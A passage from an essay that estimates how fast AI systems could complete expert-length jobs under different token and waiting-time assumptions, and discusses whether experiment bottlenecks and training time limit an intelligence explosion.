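Even the slow version would finish longer jobs sooner than the expert, because it doesn't stop at night. Five such days of work, one after another, would take it 72 hours. If both started on Monday at nine, it would finish on Thursday morning and the expert on Friday at five.

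Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters:

| Changed assumption | Standard, at first | Premium, at first | Standard, after two years | Premium, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 3.4 | 9.0 | 14.5 |
| 200,000 tokens at first | 4.2 | 11.7 | 14.9 | 15.8 |
| 20 million tokens at first | 0.06 | 0.42 | 1.8 | 7.9 |
| Tokens only halve in two years | 0.56 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 8.8 |
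| 2 hours of waiting | 0.50 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 3 minutes of waiting | 0.57 | 4.2 | 18 | 79 |

At the start, whether the system is faster than the expert depends on how many tokens it needs. With 200,000 tokens, it is much faster even in standard service. If it needs 20 million, it takes more than 17 times as long as the expert in standard service and is still slower in premium service. Waiting adds little to the total at this stage, because the system spends nearly all its time writing.

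After two years, waiting is the main limit on the system's speed. If a job takes the expert eight hours, half an hour of waiting limits the system to 16 times the expert's speed, however fast it thinks. To reach Amodei's upper figure of 100 times, the waiting would have to fall below five minutes.

How long a slow start lasts depends on how quickly reasoning gets shorter. If the first system needed 20 million tokens and its successors two years later still needed 10 million, the standard service would still be almost four times slower than the expert. The rate used here comes from questions with short, definite answers, so it is the assumption that most needs better evidence.

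### Research that waits for experiments

Much of the interest in speed comes from the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Newman doubted that a huge AI workforce would speed up AI research in proportion. His *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* cites an estimate that staff account for only 18% of the cost of training a leading model, so replacing them all with free AI labour would leave at least 82% of it. A hundred times as many researchers would also have to share the same chips for their experiments, so they would produce more ideas than they could test, just as the easiest improvements were running out. He could imagine the pace of progress doubling for several years, or only holding steady for a little longer.

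Kokotajlo accepted that the slowest step sets the limit, but still expected AI research to become more than ten times faster overall. Whether that is possible depends on how much less time teams can spend waiting for experiments. Even if thinking were instant, a team that now spends half its time waiting would have to cut that wait to a fifth of its current length to become ten times faster.

There are ways to do that. Newman himself suggested that AI researchers much better than human ones might learn more from each experiment, or predict how a large model would behave from tests on small ones. The software improvements that Forethought emphasises would also make experiments need less compute. Faster thinking alone does none of this, though a system that thinks faster could use the time it saves to design better experiments. A training run that has to last three months leaves much less room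 for such savings.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* cites time lags in every feedback loop as a reason not to expect an extremely sudden change. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models this delay as the "generation time", the time from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. Growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Suppose each generation now takes nine months of research and three months of training. Making the research ten times faster would cut the generation time to 3.9 months, and making it 100 times faster would cut it to 3.1. The generation time can't approach zero unless training gets shorter too. Progress could still be very fast, since growth can be faster than exponential without heading towards infinity at a fixed date.

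Thinking also uses chips that could run experiments. If a laboratory makes its AI researchers think faster by using more computing power per token, it has less left to test their ideas. Shortening their reasoning instead lets them finish sooner and frees chips for more experiments.
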